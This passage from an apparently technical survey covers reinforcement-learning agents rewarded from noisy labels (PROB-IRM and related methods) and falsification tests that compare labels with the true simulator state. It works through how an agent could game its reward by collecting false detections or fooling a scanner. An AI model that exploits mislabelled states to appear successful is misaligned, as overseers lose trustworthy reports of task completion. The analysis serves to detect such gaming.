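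Across the four environments, temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as an agent with access to the true labels. Agents with memory but without the reward machine made little progress. However, in each of the three larger environments, Li and colleagues trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes with true labels.

### Rewards computed from noisy labels

An agent can be rewarded for a labelling error when the reward is computed from the noisy labels. PROB-IRM computes reward this way, and it also learns the reward machine instead of receiving it from an engineer. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on the grid of offices where the agent fetches coffee, and tested sensors whose detections had a 100, 90, 80 or 50 percent chance of being correct.

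Even an accurate sensor can produce figures this low. Suppose a coffee sensor gives the right reading 99 percent of the time, whether or not coffee is present. Only two of the grid's 108 cells have coffee, so most readings come from cells without it, where any detection is false. As a result, a detection is correct only 65 percent of the time.

When the sensors for the first required event were noisy, PROB-IRM often matched agents that had a handwritten machine. It did worse than them on a coffee-and-mail task at the highest noise level, and on a task that required visiting four places in order at the two highest noise levels. When all three sensors for the coffee task were noisy, training at 50 percent did not finish within 24 hours, and 75 percent was roughly the practical limit.

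The 2026 successor, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, replaced the tables of learned values with neural networks and added a continuous environment where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. It tested sensor confidence of 100, 90 and 80 percent. The baselines were an agent with a handwritten reward machine, an older method that learns a machine but assumes the labels are correct, and a recurrent neural network without a machine.

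| Task | PROB-IRM | Method that assumes correct labels | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee; coffee and mail | close to the handwritten machine at every noise level | good without noise, much worse with it | never reliable |
| Four places in order | good at 100 and 90 percent, worse at 80 | good without noise, fails with it | fails |
| Three colours | good at every noise level | good without noise, worse with it | learns more slowly |
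| Four colours | good at every noise level | fails even without noise | no progress |

At 80 percent confidence, performance held up for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. The chance that a successful run contains no labelling errors shrinks exponentially with its length, so the algorithm that learns the machine has few error-free examples of long tasks.

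An agent could exploit PROB-IRM's reward by collecting false detections. At each step, the agent receives the increase in the estimated probability that it has completed the task, minus the increase in the estimated probability that it has failed. Suppose an agent has its coffee and stands on an empty cell, and only the office sensor is noisy, with the same 99 percent accuracy. The grid has one office, so a detection is correct 48 percent of the time. The first false detection raises the estimated probability of completion to about 0.48, and the second raises it to about 0.73. The algorithm ends an episode when the estimated probability that the episode is over reaches one half, so the agent has earned 0.73 without visiting the office. Two false detections take 200 steps on average, well within the task's 500-step limit.

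The experiments give slight evidence of this effect. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, PROB-IRM did better than the agent with the handwritten machine. The study's explanation is that false detections accumulate in the handwritten machine and may end the episode too early, whereas the learned machine moves more slowly towards completion.

PROB-IRM also receives the true outcome of each episode (success, failure or neither), which a search over labels lacks, and compares it with the final estimate. In the example, the estimate gives the true outcome, "neither", a probability of 0.27. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.3. PROB-IRM searches for a new machine when the average error exceeds 0.6, so a policy that habitually earned its reward by waiting would trigger a search.

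None of these studies reports a policy that sought out mislabelled states, but none was designed to look for one. Most of the noise in the PROB-IRM studies came from random sensor errors, which an agent could wait for but not find by going to a particular place. One test in the 2026 study replaced the random sensors with trained classifiers. A classifier gives the same output for the same input, so its errors can recur in particular places, as with the poster. Both PROB-IRM and the agent with the handwritten machine performed below their best in that test, but the study does not examine whether they had learned to visit misread cells.

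Agents have more opportunity to exploit labelling errors in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), which trains a labelling function on a fixed set of labelled recordings, then trains agents on rewards computed entirely from its output. No true label or reward corrects the agent during this second stage, so a policy that reaches a state the labelling function mislabels is rewarded for it. The evaluation, however, used the true meaning of each task, so false successes did not count. By that measure, the agents did better than ones whose rewards came from models trained on whole tasks instead of individual propositions.

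### Comparing the labels with the true state

A simulator usually knows where the parcel is, whatever the scanner reports. A tester can therefore evaluate the formula twice, once on the labels and once on the true state, and look for a run that satisfies the first version and violates the second. An ordinary falsifier can do this if the tester gives it the implication

φ on the labels → φ on the true state.

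Its robustness is the larger of the negated robustness on the labels and the robustness on the true state, so it is negative only if robustness is positive on the labels and negative on the true state.

One example is a single request under the ten-minute rule. The scanner gives a reading between 0 and 1 and sets the label "delivered" to true when the reading is above 0.5. The parcel is actually delivered when it comes within half a metre of the desk. The scanner hangs three metres from the desk.

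| Run | Highest scanner reading | Parcel's closest distance to desk | Robustness on labels | Robustness on true state | Robustness of the implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the parcel | 0.90 | 0.1 m | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Stays on the dock | 0.10 | 30 m | −0.40 | −29.5 | 0.40 |
| Passes the scanner with the parcel half hidden | 0.45 | 3 m | −0.05 | −2.5 | 0.05 |
| Holds the parcel up to the scanner and leaves | 0.80 | 3 m | 0.30 | −2.5 | −0.30 |

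The third run is not yet an exploit, but it is close, and the optimizer can use its low value to guide the search. A slightly higher scanner reading with the parcel still three metres from the desk would make it an exploit. However, the scanner's readings and the distances have different scales, so the scale problem from the transmission tests can occur here too.

This comparison needs a deadline, because no finite run violates the open-ended delivery rule on the true state. The comparison can also miss a false label in a run with several requests. If the scanner fails to record one delivery, the labels violate the rule, and the implication holds whatever happens to the other parcels.

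A tester can avoid both problems by checking the label directly:

G(delivered label → parcel on desk).

This is a safety property. A run up to its first false label is a bad prefix, so a finite test can expose the scanner trick even when the delivery rule has no deadline. However, the check also reports harmless errors, such as a false "delivered" when no request is open. For "request" and "collision", missing labels cause the harm, so the implication must go from the true event to the label.

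If the falsifier tests one fixed courier, it finds only the errors that this courier encounters. To find out what a differently trained courier might do, the tester can train an adversarial policy and reward it for runs that succeed according to the labels but fail in the true state. It takes less work to train on the labels as usual and then score the result on the true state, as *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* does.

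A gap between the two scores may still be due to random error. Comparing how often false labels occur under the trained policy and under a simple scripted courier can help show whether it is. If a false "delivered" label occurs in 1 percent of steps under the script and 40 percent under the trained policy, the policy has probably learned to produce them. This test would miss the courier that parks and waits, because its rate stays at 1 percent, but its true score would reveal the problem because it never delivers anything.

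All of this assumes that the simulated scanner makes the same mistakes as the real one. Many simulators compute "delivered" directly from the parcel's position, so the labels are correct by construction and the search finds nothing, even if the real scanner is easy to fool.

### When the detector is a neural network

If the labels come from camera images, the tester also has to search over lighting, clothing, posters and anything else the camera might see. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) proposes dividing the work between a temporal-logic falsifier and a separate analysis of the learned component, which work together.

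The courier's collision rule shows why a division helps. Suppose the courier drives at one metre per second and needs one metre to stop. A person steps into its path and leaves after three seconds. The tester first runs the simulator without images, once with a detector that always detects the person and once with a detector that never does.

| Distance when the person appears | Detector always sees the person | Detector never sees the person |
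|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 m | collision | collision |
| 1 to 3 m | no collision | collision |
| More than 3 m | no collision | no collision |

The detector affects the outcome only between one and three metres, so the tester needs to search only that range for images the detector misreads. The tester then has to test any such image in the full simulation, because a detector that misses a person in one frame may see them in the next, in time to stop.

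The same division works for the scanner trick. A first search, without images, can find the moments when a false "delivered" label would close an open request. A second search can then look for views of the parcel, or of a poster, that produce the false label at those moments.

### Discretized signals in the competition

Labels can also differ from the facts when no scanner or camera is involved. One example is FalCAuN, some of whose reported violations the organizer of the 2026 falsification competition could not confirm. FalCAuN discretizes its signals, and a discretized signal is a kind of label because it replaces the full signal with a coarser description.

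A tool that samples a signal too rarely can report a violation that did not happen. One requirement that Khandait and colleagues list for the levitating magnet includes the condition F[0,1](position > 3.2), which means the magnet must be above 3.2 at some moment in the first second. Suppose a tool keeps one reading every half second, and the magnet is above 3.2 only between 0.6 and 0.9 seconds. The readings at 0, 0.5 and 1 second are all too low, so the tool reports a violation. The competition's model produces a sample every hundredth of a second, and a replay at that resolution would show that the magnet met the condition.

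Coarse readings can also miss violations. If a car exceeds its speed limit for a fifth of a second between two readings, the tool records a pass. The organizer replays only submitted violations, which catches false alarms but not missed violations. A labelling exploit is a missed violation, so to find one by replay, the organizer would also have to replay runs that the tool recorded as passes.

### What the comparison cannot reveal

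The comparison fails if the label and the reference share an error. If the scanner and the simulator both take the addressee's desk from an outdated floor plan, a parcel left at the old desk counts as delivered in both. Human reference labels can also share an error with a detector. A detector trained on the judgements of the people the robot claw fooled would probably repeat their mistake. A second detector helps only insofar as its errors differ from the first's.

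The comparison also does not help when a program computes a proposition correctly but the proposition is a poor choice. If "delivered" means that the parcel came within half a metre of the desk, the courier can drop the parcel from a height, or carry it past the desk and take it away again. The label is true and matches the simulator's state, so both robustness values are positive, but the addressee has a broken parcel or no parcel.

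Learned reward machines can have a similar fault even when every label is correct. The 2026 PROB-IRM study describes a variant of the coffee task in which the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Every successful run includes coffee, so the method would learn a simpler machine that requires only a visit to the office. The two machines accept the same runs in that building, so no search there can tell them apart. If someone opens a second door to the office, an agent can earn the full reward without fetching coffee.
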